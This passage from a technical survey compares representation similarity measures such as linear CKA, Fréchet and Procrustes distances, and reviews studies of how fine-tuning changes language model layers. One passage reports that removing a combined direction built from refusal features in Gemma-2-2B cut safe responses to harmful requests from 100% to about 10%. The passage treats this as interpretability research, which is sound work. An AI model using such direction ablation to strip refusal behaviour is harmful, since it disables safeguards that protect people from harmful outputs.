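The two measures also weight the spectral tail differently, which can reverse a ranking even without noise or differences in size. In the earlier spectrum, with one eigenvalue of 50 and one hundred of 0.5, deleting half of the tail lowers linear CKA only to 0.998 but gives a Fréchet distance of 25, a quarter of the total variance. Halving the spread of the long direction lowers linear CKA further, to 0.961, but gives a smaller Fréchet distance of 12.5. The Fréchet distances keep the same order when each representation is rescaled to unit total variance, at 0.27 for the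 deleted tail and 0.10 for the shortened direction. The rankings differ because each deleted direction adds its full variance to the unscaled Fréchet distance, while removing fifty small directions barely changes linear CKA when one direction is much longer.

Linear CKA and the Fréchet distance can therefore disagree about which of two layers changed more during fine-tuning, or which of two fine-tuning recipes changed the model more, even when both are calculated correctly. A claim that one layer "changed most" should name the measure used.

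### Two uses of the Bures distance

The Procrustes distance links linear CKA and the Fréchet distance. The covariance term of the Fréchet distance is the squared Bures distance between the two $d$ by $d$ covariance matrices. Linear CKA compares the two $n$ by $n$ Gram matrices. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* proves that the squared Bures distance between these Gram matrices equals the squared Procrustes distance.

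Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centered tables, with Gram matrices $K$ and $L$, and let $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ be the singular values of $X^\top Y$. The trace of the formula's square root, $\text{Tr}\left(K^{1/2}LK^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}$, equals the sum of these singular values. This sum is also the largest overlap with $X$ that any rotation of $Y$ can reach. The formula's remaining terms, $\text{Tr}K$ and $\text{Tr}L$, are the total squared lengths of the two clouds, so the two distances are equal.

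Exchanging the roles of rows and columns gives a matching description of the Fréchet distance. The Procrustes distance keeps the inputs paired and allows any rotation of the hidden dimensions. The covariance term keeps the hidden dimensions fixed and allows any rotation of the list of inputs, which includes every reordering. Both start from the average squared movement between paired, centered hidden states and then remove whatever the permitted rotation can remove. These are the results for the toy cloud of four inputs, all divided by $n$:

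| Change to the toy cloud | Average squared movement | Squared Procrustes distance | Covariance term of the Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Inputs B and C swapped | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Doubled in size | 5 | 5 | 5 |

(Dividing by $n-1$ instead changes the 4 in the first row to the 5.33 given earlier.) The first two rows mirror each other because swapping two inputs changes the Gram matrix in the same way that a 90-degree rotation changes the covariance matrix.

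Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance therefore use the same objects, but they don't measure the same thing. To compare them on one scale, the duality paper uses the normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which is 1 minus half the squared Procrustes distance after scaling both clouds to a total squared length of 1:

$$\text{NBS}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}K\,\text{Tr}L}},\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

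Linear CKA adds up the squares of the singular values, so the large ones dominate, while NBS adds up the values themselves. The two clouds described earlier share one direction with half of the variance and have 500 other directions with nothing in common. Linear CKA between them is 0.998, but NBS is 0.5, which matches the share of variance they have in common.

In simulations with random matrices, the duality paper found that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three. It also proves limits on how far apart they can be. If both Gram matrices have rank $r$,

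$$\frac{\text{CKA}}{r}\le\text{NBS}^2\le r\,\text{CKA}$$

For $r=1$, NBS² and linear CKA are equal. For $r=100$, a linear CKA of 0.5 allows any NBS from 0.07 to 1, so one score gives little information about the other. Hidden states of language models almost always have a rank in the hundreds or more.

The paper recommends deciding case by case whether the simpler geometry of linear CKA is good enough, and doesn't argue that the Bures distance is better in general. It does warn that optimising CKA by gradient descent can lead to matrices with negative eigenvalues, which can't be Gram matrices of any real cloud of points.

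### What a small Procrustes distance guarantees

Harvey and colleagues, whose work on decoders explains linear CKA as average agreement between linear readouts, also worked out how strongly the Procrustes distance constrains those readouts. Scale both Gram matrices to a trace of 1. Let $P$ be the Procrustes distance between the scaled clouds, so $P^2$ lies between 0 and 2. Let $D^2$ be the average squared difference between the two models' readouts over random targets, which equals $\lVert K-L\rVert_F^2$. Finally, let $R$ be the participation ratio of the difference $K-L$, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Then

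$$\frac{P^4}{R}\le D^2\le\frac{4P^2-P^4}{R}$$

The upper bound shows that representations with similar shapes must have similar readouts. Both matrices have the same trace, so the eigenvalues of their difference sum to zero, and at least one is positive and one negative. $R$ is therefore at least 2, which means $D^2$ is at most $2P^2$. If $P^2$ is 0.01, the average squared difference between readouts is at most 0.02.

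A small $D$ guarantees a small $P$ only when $R$ is small. Rearranging the lower bound gives $P^2\le\sqrt{R}\,D$. If $D$ is 0.1 and $R$ is 2, then $P^2$ is at most 0.14, so the shapes must be similar. If $R$ is 1,000, the bound is 3.2, which is above the maximum of 2 and so does not restrict $P^2$. Harvey and colleagues generated pairs of random 50 by 50 matrices of several kinds, and the distances filled the region that the bounds allow. Cloos and colleagues had observed in 2024 that high Procrustes similarity goes with high CKA in practice, and the upper bound helps explain why.

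One complication is that $D^2$ is an absolute difference, while linear CKA is relative to the strength of each model's readouts. Two unrelated clouds that each spread evenly over 500 directions have a $D^2$ of only 0.004, because readouts from such flat clouds are weak. Linear CKA is 0 all the same. If both clouds have the same participation ratio, PR, then $1-\text{CKA}$ equals $\text{PR}\cdot D^2/2$, and the bounds become

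$$\frac{\text{PR}\cdot P^4}{2R}\le1-\text{CKA}\le\frac{\text{PR}\,(4P^2-P^4)}{2R}$$

Linear CKA can therefore be high despite a large Procrustes distance only if $R$ is much larger than PR, meaning that the difference between the models is spread over many more directions than the main structure of each cloud. This is true of the pair with 501 directions, where PR is about 4, $R$ is 1,000 and $P^2$ is 1, halfway between its values for identical and unrelated clouds. The lower bound on $1-\text{CKA}$ is then 0.002, which equals the actual value of $1-\text{CKA}$.

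When a language model's variance is concentrated in a few directions, linear CKA can miss disagreement in the remaining low-variance directions. For such models, the Procrustes distance is useful alongside linear CKA because it needs the same paired inputs and gives more weight to disagreement in those directions.

None of these bounds applies to the Fréchet distance. Reassigning one run's representations to different inputs keeps the distance at zero, while linear CKA falls to chance. Rotating the representations can raise the distance's covariance term to its maximum even though linear CKA stays at 1.

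### When both must be small

Linear CKA and the Fréchet distance must agree when the hidden states barely move. Let $\delta$ be the root-mean-square movement of the centered hidden states divided by their root-mean-square distance from the mean. The covariance term of the Fréchet distance is the lowest average squared movement that could change one covariance into the other, so it can't exceed $\delta^2$ times the total variance.

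For linear CKA, write the second table as $Y=X+E$. The Gram matrix then changes by

$$L-K=XE^\top+EX^\top+EE^\top$$

The size of each of the first two terms is at most the largest singular value of $X$ times $\lVert E\rVert_F$. The square of that singular value is an eigenvalue of $K$, so it can't exceed $\lVert K\rVert_F$. The total squared length of the cloud, $\text{Tr}K$, equals $\sqrt{\text{PR}}\,\lVert K\rVert_F$. Putting these together, the change in the Gram matrix as a fraction of its norm is at most

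$$\varepsilon=2\delta\,\text{PR}^{1/4}+\delta^2\sqrt{\text{PR}}$$

and, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1, linear CKA is at least $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. For a participation ratio of 16, this gives:

| Typical movement, as a share of the radius | Linear CKA at least | Covariance term at most, as a share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A lightly fine-tuned model will therefore look almost unchanged on both measures, apart from any shift of the mean. A slight rotation and a slight stretch can still rank in opposite orders on the two measures, because the rotation leaves linear CKA at exactly 1. When the change is large, one measure can be at its extreme while the other is at its ideal value.

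Measures of change often agree across fine-tuning runs that start from the same model. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, and recorded how well each run kept its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For runs trained on textures and traffic signs, the rank correlation with retained accuracy was 0.952 for CKA and −0.945 for embedding drift. Given these two values, the rank correlation between CKA and embedding drift must be −0.80 or stronger.

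Like the Fréchet distance, embedding drift is sensitive to changes that CKA ignores, so its agreement with CKA is informative. The two probably agreed because the runs differed mainly in how strongly training changed the model, and a stronger change tends to move every measure at once. We can't expect the same agreement for models from different seeds, because they differ from the start by an arbitrary rotation, which CKA ignores.

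### BERT and its 23 distilled versions

Dandapanthula and colleagues provide the closest comparison of linear CKA with a Gaussian distance on real language models, because they also computed linear CKA between BERT and 23 distilled versions of it. The distilled versions are smaller models trained to imitate BERT. They have 2 to 12 layers and widths of 128 to 768, and the smallest has 4.4 million weights, compared with BERT's 110 million. The researchers ran the models on Amazon reviews and news articles.

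Their distance is the inner product Gromov–Wasserstein (IGW) distance. It compares the inner product of two hidden states in one model with the inner product of their partners in the other, and it chooses the pairing that makes the average squared difference smallest. For two centred Gaussians with sorted variances $\lambda_k$ and $\mu_k$, the result is

$$\text{IGW}=\sqrt{\sum_k(\lambda_k-\mu_k)^2}$$

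The IGW distance compares inner products, as linear CKA does, but like the Fréchet distance it needs no paired inputs and depends on overall scale. For centred point clouds, it is at most $\lVert K-L\rVert_F/n$, where $K$ and $L$ are the Gram matrices, because the true pairing of inputs is one of the pairings it minimises over.

The IGW distance differs from the Fréchet distance in how it treats rotation, location and the spectrum. Rotating the cloud with variances 9 and 1 by 90 degrees gives a Fréchet distance of 8 and an IGW distance of 0. Adding the same vector to both clouds doesn't change the Fréchet distance but can change the IGW distance, because inner products depend on the origin. Dandapanthula and colleagues give an example with two Gaussians that both have variances of 2 and 1 and are centred at (½, 0) and (−½, 0). The Fréchet distance between them is 1, but the IGW distance is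 0 because rotating the plane by 180 degrees maps one onto the other. The IGW formula also compares variances instead of standard deviations, so high-variance directions dominate it even more than they dominate the Fréchet distance.

The IGW distance has no general formula when the means aren't zero, and a numerical search can stop at the wrong answer. In the example with two Gaussians, a search that starts from no rotation stays at a squared distance of 4 when the correct value is 0. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore computed upper and lower bounds for each BERT comparison. The bounds differed by at most 1.5% of the upper bound for the reviews and 3.7% for the news articles, so numerical error is not a serious concern.

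Models closer to BERT on one measure tended to be closer on the other, but only loosely:

| Texts | Correlation between IGW distance and linear CKA | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | −0.504 | 0.014 |
| News articles | −0.198 | 0.365 |

A perfect inverse linear relationship would give a correlation of −1. The IGW distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in linear CKA on the reviews. It accounts for about 4% on the news articles, which could easily be due to chance.

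Even the stronger correlation is hard to interpret because the 23 models form a grid of depths and widths. They aren't independent samples, and a model's size may affect both measures without any direct link between them. The formulas also predict a weak relationship, since the IGW distance depends on each cloud's location and overall size, which linear CKA removes, and ignores the pairing of inputs, which linear CKA uses. The result shows that distilled models can rank differently on two reasonable measures, but it doesn't show how the Fréchet distance would rank them. That distance requires equal widths and a shared coordinate system, and most of these models have neither in common with BERT.

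### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to compute both linear CKA and the full Fréchet distance on the same pairs of trained models. Singh limits drift in fine-tuning with a version of the Fréchet distance that omits covariances, divided by the layer's width to keep layers comparable. Singh doesn't compare this distance with CKA. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes linear CKA and the Procrustes distance between base and fine-tuned models. Armenta compares networks on nine measures, including debiased linear CKA, the Procrustes distance and a Bures similarity, but not the Fréchet distance.

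Krishnagopal comes closest, with a check on small networks that learned parity tasks of increasing difficulty, in which the answer depended on a combination of one to four inputs. Krishnagopal measured the networks' paths through training with the Bures distance, then with $\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}}$ and the plain Frobenius distance. In runs stopped at 75% validation accuracy, the average Bures path length rose from 0.29 for the easiest task to 3.69 for the hardest. All three distances ranked the four tasks in the same order on average, and the full order appeared in 10 of 10 runs with the Bures distance, 9 with CKA and 8 with Frobenius.

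This is encouraging but limited evidence that the measures agree. The path lengths for the easiest and hardest tasks differed more than tenfold, so even a rough measure could order them. Normalising the covariances also removed differences in overall size, and all checkpoints of a run shared the same coordinates, so two of the main reasons for the measures to disagree were absent.

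## Finding what fine-tuning changed, layer by layer

A base model and its fine-tuned descendant share a coordinate system, so all four measures apply without alignment. Computing the measures at every layer shows where the hidden states changed and how.

### The procedure

1. Collect two probe sets, one from the fine-tuning domain and one of unrelated texts. Each table needs several times as many rows as the layer has dimensions, or the covariance term of the Fréchet distance will come out too high.
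2. Run the base model, the fine-tuned model and one or more reference runs on both sets. Use the same tokens and recording points throughout, and leave out the first token.
3. At each layer, compare the fine-tuned model and every reference run with the base model. Compute linear CKA, the mean and covariance terms of the Fréchet distance, and the average squared movement of the centered hidden states.
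4. Compute effective rank, the participation ratio and the total variance for each model separately.
5. Plot each result against depth, with the reference runs on the same axes.

Hidden states are often much larger in late layers, so distances from different layers are easier to compare after dividing each one by the base model's total variance at that layer.

The mean shift is the difference between the two models' average hidden states, and its squared length is the mean term. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures its length separately for each benchmark, which is good practice. If the shift has the same length and direction on domain texts and unrelated texts, fine-tuning has probably added much the same vector to every hidden state.

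Separating prompt tokens from answer tokens can also help. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares translation models fine-tuned for different languages. CKA between them was often above 0.95 on the source text, even at layer 36, but fell below 0.20 in some cases on the translations. A single score for all tokens would have hidden this contrast. If each model read translations in its own language, part of the drop comes from differences between the texts.

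### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on medical questions and measures three layers. All the numbers here are invented. For simplicity, the base model's cloud has the same spectrum at each layer, with one eigenvalue of 50 and one hundred of 0.5, so its effective rank is 20 and its participation ratio is 4.0. The company also fine-tunes three copies of the base model on harmless texts as reference runs. These are the results on medical questions:

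| | Linear CKA | Mean term | Covariance term | Average squared movement, centered | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference runs, all layers | 0.98 or more | 4 or less | 2 or less | 3 or less | 18 to 21 | 3.7 to 4.2 |
| Layer 8 | 1.00 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Layer 16 | 0.81 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Layer 24 | 0.81 | 30 | 25 | 35 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

At layer 8, only the mean term is outside the reference range. Every hidden state has moved by the same vector, which has a length of about 5.5.

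At layer 16, the shift remains, but CKA has also dropped. The covariance term of the Fréchet distance is zero, so the cloud has kept its shape, and the drop in CKA shows that the inputs have changed places within it. In this example, the inputs' old and new positions along the cloud's long direction have a correlation of 0.9. That direction dominates the CKA score, so CKA is close to the squared correlation, 0.81.

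At layer 24, the model has also lost directions. Effective rank has fallen by almost two thirds and the covariance term of the Fréchet distance is 25, while CKA has barely changed, from 0.812 to 0.809. Total variance has fallen from 100 to 75 but the largest eigenvalue is still 50, so fine-tuning removed low-variance directions and did not increase the variance along the largest one.

With CKA alone, layer 8 would have looked unchanged, and layers 16 and 24 would have looked the same. The total Fréchet distance is 30 at both layer 8 and layer 16, so it would not have revealed the rearrangement.

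Now suppose that on unrelated texts the mean term is again 30 at every layer and everything else is within the reference range. The shift is then general, but the rearrangement and the lost directions are specific to medical questions. A sensible next step is to read the questions that moved farthest at layer 16 after centering.

Real changes are rarely this simple. For example, a rotation would raise the covariance term of the Fréchet distance without lowering CKA. A result outside the reference range shows only that the hidden states changed in an unusual way, and the model's behaviour may be unaffected.

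### Change usually grows towards the output

The broadest evidence on where fine-tuning changes a model comes from *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Jayadev Billa, April 2026), which covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with about 0.1 to 6.9 billion weights. Most are transformers, but one is a recurrent network and one is a state-space model. Billa recorded hidden states at seven depths, from 10% of the way through the network to the last layer, and averaged them within each of 290 short probe texts. Billa then compared the averaged states before and after fine-tuning at each depth, using both 1 minus linear CKA and the Procrustes distance, with the two sets of states scaled to equal size for the latter.

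Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven values. In 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods, the line sloped upwards towards the output, and the two measures agreed on the direction every time. The one exception was almost flat.

Layers nearer the output tended to change more even when training continued a model's original objective on Wikipedia text. More change near the output is therefore a normal result of further training, and it is informative only where it exceeds the change in a reference run. The change usually increased more steeply toward the output for objectives less like pretraining, so the reference run should use the same kind of objective as the run under study.

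The whole profile is more useful than the slope, because the slope can be upward even when the last layer didn't change most. One of the objectives, SimCSE, trains a model to give similar vectors to two noisy copies of the same text. When Billa used it on Pythia-160m, the Procrustes distance rose from 0.13 at 10% depth to 1.18 at 40%, then fell to 0.57 at the last layer, but the fitted slope was still 0.42. In 8 of the 20 ordinary runs listed for this model, the peak came before the last layer.

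The paper also concludes that architecture determines how widely the change spreads through a network. Measured by CKA, the last layer accounts for 98 to 100% of the total change in GPT-2 and OPT, but only 47% in Pythia. The figure for GPT-2 and OPT may partly be a measurement artefact. When OPT-125m was trained further on its original objective, the last layer's share of the change was 100% by CKA but 56% by Procrustes distance. In GPT-2 after SimCSE training, the Procrustes distance at 90% depth was 0.36, while CKA had dropped by only 0.006.

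A few very large directions could cause such a gap, and averaging over tokens can create such a direction. If the first token's vector has a length of 3,000, it adds a vector of length 300 to the average of a ten-token text and one of length 150 to that of a twenty-token text. The averages then differ mainly by text length, which is the same for both models. Late blocks remove the huge vector, so the other changes would noticeably affect CKA only at the end. The Procrustes distance is less sensitive to this problem but still affected, because the large direction also inflates the size used to normalize both clouds.

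### Equal steps in every layer

Late layers are closer to the loss and tend to receive larger updates during training, which could explain the whole pattern. Billa tested this by rescaling each layer's update after every training step. If $W_\ell$ stands for the weights of layer $\ell$ and $\Delta W_\ell$ for the update, the rescaling enforces

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}=0.001$$

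The direction of each update stays the same. If larger updates were the only cause, the slope should vanish.

The slope survived in some models and vanished in others. In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, it remained positive for 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective. Each block in these models applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and then passes the result to a feed-forward network. Pythia and CodeGen run the two steps side by side, and there the slope survived in only 2 of 8 cases. These are Procrustes distances for models that continued their original objective:

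| Model | Updates | 10% depth | 40% depth | 90% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | ordinary | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| BERT-base | equal | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| OPT-125m | ordinary | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| OPT-125m | equal | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | ordinary | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-160m | equal | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

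BERT's slope hardly changed, but the relative difference between its early and late layers became much smaller. The last layer changed five times as much as the layer at 10% depth with ordinary updates, but only 1.8 times as much with equal updates. Pythia's slope fell to zero because the middle layers changed most, not because all layers changed equally.

The difference between the two block designs did not persist in larger models. With equal updates, the slope for OPT fell from 0.30 at 125 million weights to 0.10 at 1.3 billion, while the slope for Pythia rose from 0 at 160 million to 0.27 at 1.4 billion. Each of the larger models had only one such run, which is too few to establish a trend, but the results count against a simple rule based on block design.

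Larger updates therefore explain part of the usual profile, by an amount that depends on the model and the objective. The control is imperfect because the equal-step runs in the table changed the hidden states more at every depth than ordinary training did. Equal changes in weights also needn't have equal effects on hidden states. With SimCSE and a similar objective, the early layers of left-to-right models receive almost no gradient, and Billa suspects that rescaling turned these tiny gradients into large, mostly random updates.

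Changes accumulating across layers could also contribute to the slope. Each layer receives input altered by the layers before it, so its hidden states can change even if fine-tuning left its own weights unchanged. To isolate one layer's contribution, one can feed the same hidden states into the base and fine-tuned versions of that layer and compare the outputs.

### Supervised fine-tuning from 1B to 32B parameters

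*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared released base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using Mistral-7B and OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift was below 1 in most layers but rose above 12 within the last five.

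Zhao and colleagues describe the middle layers as stable, but CKA values this close to 1 understate change. A CKA of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.20 between the scaled Gram matrices, and the last layer's CKA of 0.94 corresponds to 0.35, so the last layer changed less than twice as much as a layer at 0.98. The jump in the mean shift is also hard to interpret on its own, because the hidden states become much larger in the last fifth of the network.

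A comparison must always be between the same layer of two models, because effective rank can vary widely across the layers of one model. In OLMo-2-13B, it was about 0.05 in the middle layers, apparently as a share of its maximum, and below 0.01 near the output. The base and fine-tuned models had nearly the same profile, so the late layers use few directions with or without instruction tuning. Without the base model for comparison, the low values near the output could be mistaken for a collapse caused by fine-tuning.

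Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the two versions and measured the effect on benchmarks. Swapping early or late blocks usually lowered performance, while swapping middle blocks sometimes raised it slightly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, OLMo-2-13B's accuracy fell by 0.001 when they replaced the first fifth of the layers and by 0.002 when they replaced the last fifth. It rose by 0.003 when they replaced middle blocks.

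These effects are too small to support a conclusion about which layers matter. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so even on the full exam the standard error of one model's accuracy is about 0.004. Zhao and colleagues note that the same pattern recurred across models and datasets, which is better evidence than any single difference. A swapped-in block also receives hidden states from layers it did not train with, so a drop in accuracy can reflect a poor fit between blocks as well as the loss of what the replaced block had learned.

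The effects were larger in their training experiment. They divided each model into five blocks of layers and fine-tuned only some of them with LoRA, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.375 when they trained only the second block from the input and 0.28 when they trained all five. The 1B model scored 0.135 when they trained only the last block and 0.19 when they trained all five. So the layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning are not necessarily the best to train.

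The released models come from single training runs, so this comparison can't show how much a second run of the same fine-tuning would differ. For a related reference point, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares OpenVLA, a robot-control model, with versions fine-tuned to output continuous movements instead of discrete tokens. The cosine similarity between their average hidden states was about 0.997 at layer 16 and 0.917 to 0.938 at the last layer. Four versions fine-tuned on different sets of tasks were more similar to one another, at 0.973 to 0.992 in the last layer.

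The angle between the original model and its fine-tuned versions is 20 to 24 degrees, and the angle between any two fine-tuned versions is 7 to 13 degrees. The change of output format therefore had a larger effect than the choice of tasks, although the choice of tasks also changed the last layer noticeably. Because this comparison uses only averages, it would not detect inputs whose representations had swapped places.

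### The most changed layers may not be the most important

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are also the most important. They fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. The hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

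To find the important parts, they used edge attribution patching. This method estimates how much the output would change if one connection in the network carried the signal from a damaged input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. The 400 connections with the highest estimates preserved at least 90% of the original performance. These connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Overall, the size of a change was only weakly related to importance.

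A layer can be essential to a task because the base model already used it that way, so fine-tuning may change it little. The method ranks the parts that the fine-tuned model uses, whether or not they explain its improvement over the base model.

The largest change can also be in the middle of a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to estimate the depth of floodwater from images. CKA with the base model was lowest at layer 17, where it was 0.395. It was 0.68 to 0.78 in layers 23 to 38, which encode the water's depth, so looking for the layers with the lowest CKA would have missed them.

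### A shift that centering removes

One of the clearest effects of narrow fine-tuning is a constant shift, where training adds the same vector $\delta$ to every hidden state at a layer. Linear CKA can't detect this shift at any layer because it centers the hidden states before comparing them, which removes $\delta$. The Fréchet distance does detect it, through its mean term.

The 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* have such a shift, even on unrelated web text. To test how much information the shift contains, the researchers gave GPT-5 the words they had decoded from it and text generated after adding it to a model's hidden states. GPT-5 could also send up to five prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 30 of the 33 models. Without the decoded words and the altered text, it succeeded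 for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

They also tested whether the shift affects the models' predictions. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced every hidden state's component along $\delta$ with the corresponding component from the base model. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. A Qwen model and a Llama model became better at predicting ordinary text, which supports the explanation that the shift is overfitting. The result for a Gemma model was unclear, because replacing other directions also disrupted it.

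If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always favouring baking, whatever the input. Mixing in ordinary text removes this shortcut. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the trace considerably. However, a Llama model trained on the same mixture also learned the false facts in its training data less well, so its trace may have weakened partly because it learned less.

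Broad, chat-style training left little or no detectable trace, so a large mean term on unrelated text is a good sign of narrow training. The shift also varied by token position, and the first position differed most. Centering a table that mixes positions doesn't remove this variation, so CKA can fall slightly even when the shift at each position is the same for every text.

### Changes in individual features

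A large set of features can also change while the hidden states as a whole look nearly the same. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks. Chopra compared each copy with the original in two ways, first with the raw hidden states and then with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. This autoencoder describes each hidden state with a small selection from 262,144 learned directions, many of which match recognisable concepts. These are the cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26:

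| Training data | Examples | Raw hidden states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 7, the raw similarity was at least 0.996 for every task, and the feature similarity was 0.87 to 0.95.

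The contrast is real, but part of it comes from how the two scores are calculated. A cosine of 0.960 is an angle of 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length. Chopra did not center the hidden states, so a large shared component may also have raised their cosine. The autoencoder sets every feature below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 1, a feature whose pre-threshold value drops from 1.05 to 0.95 goes from active to inactive.

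Small changes of any kind will therefore reduce the feature similarity more than the raw similarity. A useful control would be to measure how far the feature similarity falls after adding random changes of the same size to the original hidden states, or after a harmless reference fine-tuning run. Chopra reports neither measurement, so the table doesn't show that the features changed unusually.

Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers more than other training does, because 30 features switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. This conclusion has little support. The analysis listed ten features for each unusual direction of change it found, so the counts only reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Feature similarity on the safety data was higher at layer 7 (0.898) than at layer 22 (0.707), which suggests that layer 7 changed less.

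*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) defines "feature drift" as a change in when and how strongly existing features become active, as opposed to the appearance of new features. The paper studies six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families at three depths, using autoencoders trained on the base models, with 100 active features per token.

The autoencoders worked almost as well on the chat models as on the base models. On the same kind of text, the share of unexplained variance was only 2 to 3% higher for the chat model's hidden states than for the base model's. Fine-tuning had still changed some hidden states, since the cosine between the two models' vectors was below 0.9 for 13 to 17% of tokens. For those tokens, 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. If each model has 100 active features, about 18 to 67 of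 them are shared.

This supports the idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features, but the autoencoder could have missed new ones. Its squared error was 30 to 70% of the squared distance between the two models' hidden states on the same tokens.

The strongest evidence comes from a test of refusals in Gemma-2-2B. Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features whose activity in the chat model differed most between harmful and harmless requests. They combined these features to approximate a direction known to control refusal. Removing the combined direction from the chat model's hidden states lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests.

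They then repeated the selection with the base model's activity. Only 5 of the 64 features were the same, and the resulting direction had much less effect. Removing it left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time. So the features that control refusal in the chat model already existed in the base model's autoencoder, but most did not stand out on harmful requests until after fine-tuning.

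## Whether geometric drift predicts a change in behaviour

A larger geometric change doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in behaviour. Davari and colleagues moved whole groups of hidden states with almost no effect on accuracy. Hidden states can still control behaviour, since removing 64 refusal features made Gemma answer harmful requests.

### A test from 2021

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

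One specificity test compared layer 7 of a BERT model with every layer of the same model and of a second model with a different seed. Under linear CKA, the second model's layer 7 was closer to the first model's layer 7 than the first model's own layers 4 and 10 were. Procrustes distance separated layers only when they were four or five apart. PWCCA failed the test because it placed the second model's layer 7 farther away than any layer of the first model.

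To test sensitivity, they deleted principal directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and fitted a sentiment classifier to what was left. They counted the deletion as detected once the distance from the original exceeded the average distance between seeds. The classifier's accuracy was 80% at the start, and guessing would give 50%:

| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Accuracy at that point |
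|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The gap between seeds is a demanding threshold. CKA would cross a threshold based on the gap between fine-tuned copies of a single base model sooner. Still, that CKA came last here is consistent with the heavy weight it gives to high-variance directions.

Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a benchmark. They took the most accurate model in a collection as the reference, and computed the rank correlation between each model's distance from it and the difference in accuracy:

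| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | sentiment classifier | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted directions | sentiment classifier | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, a test of logical shortcuts | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | test with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

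The HANS result is the most encouraging. The 100 fine-tuned models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their HANS scores ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and their hidden states on ordinary sentences gave some indication of which models would fail. The measures were almost useless in the last two rows, where the pretraining seed also varied.

### The Geometric Canary

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, tested whether drift could serve as an early warning. Raju first compared 23 pairs of released models from 11 families. Nearly every pair was a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Raju ran both models in each pair on four sets of 50 prompts, averaged the last layer's hidden states over tokens and scaled each average to length 1.

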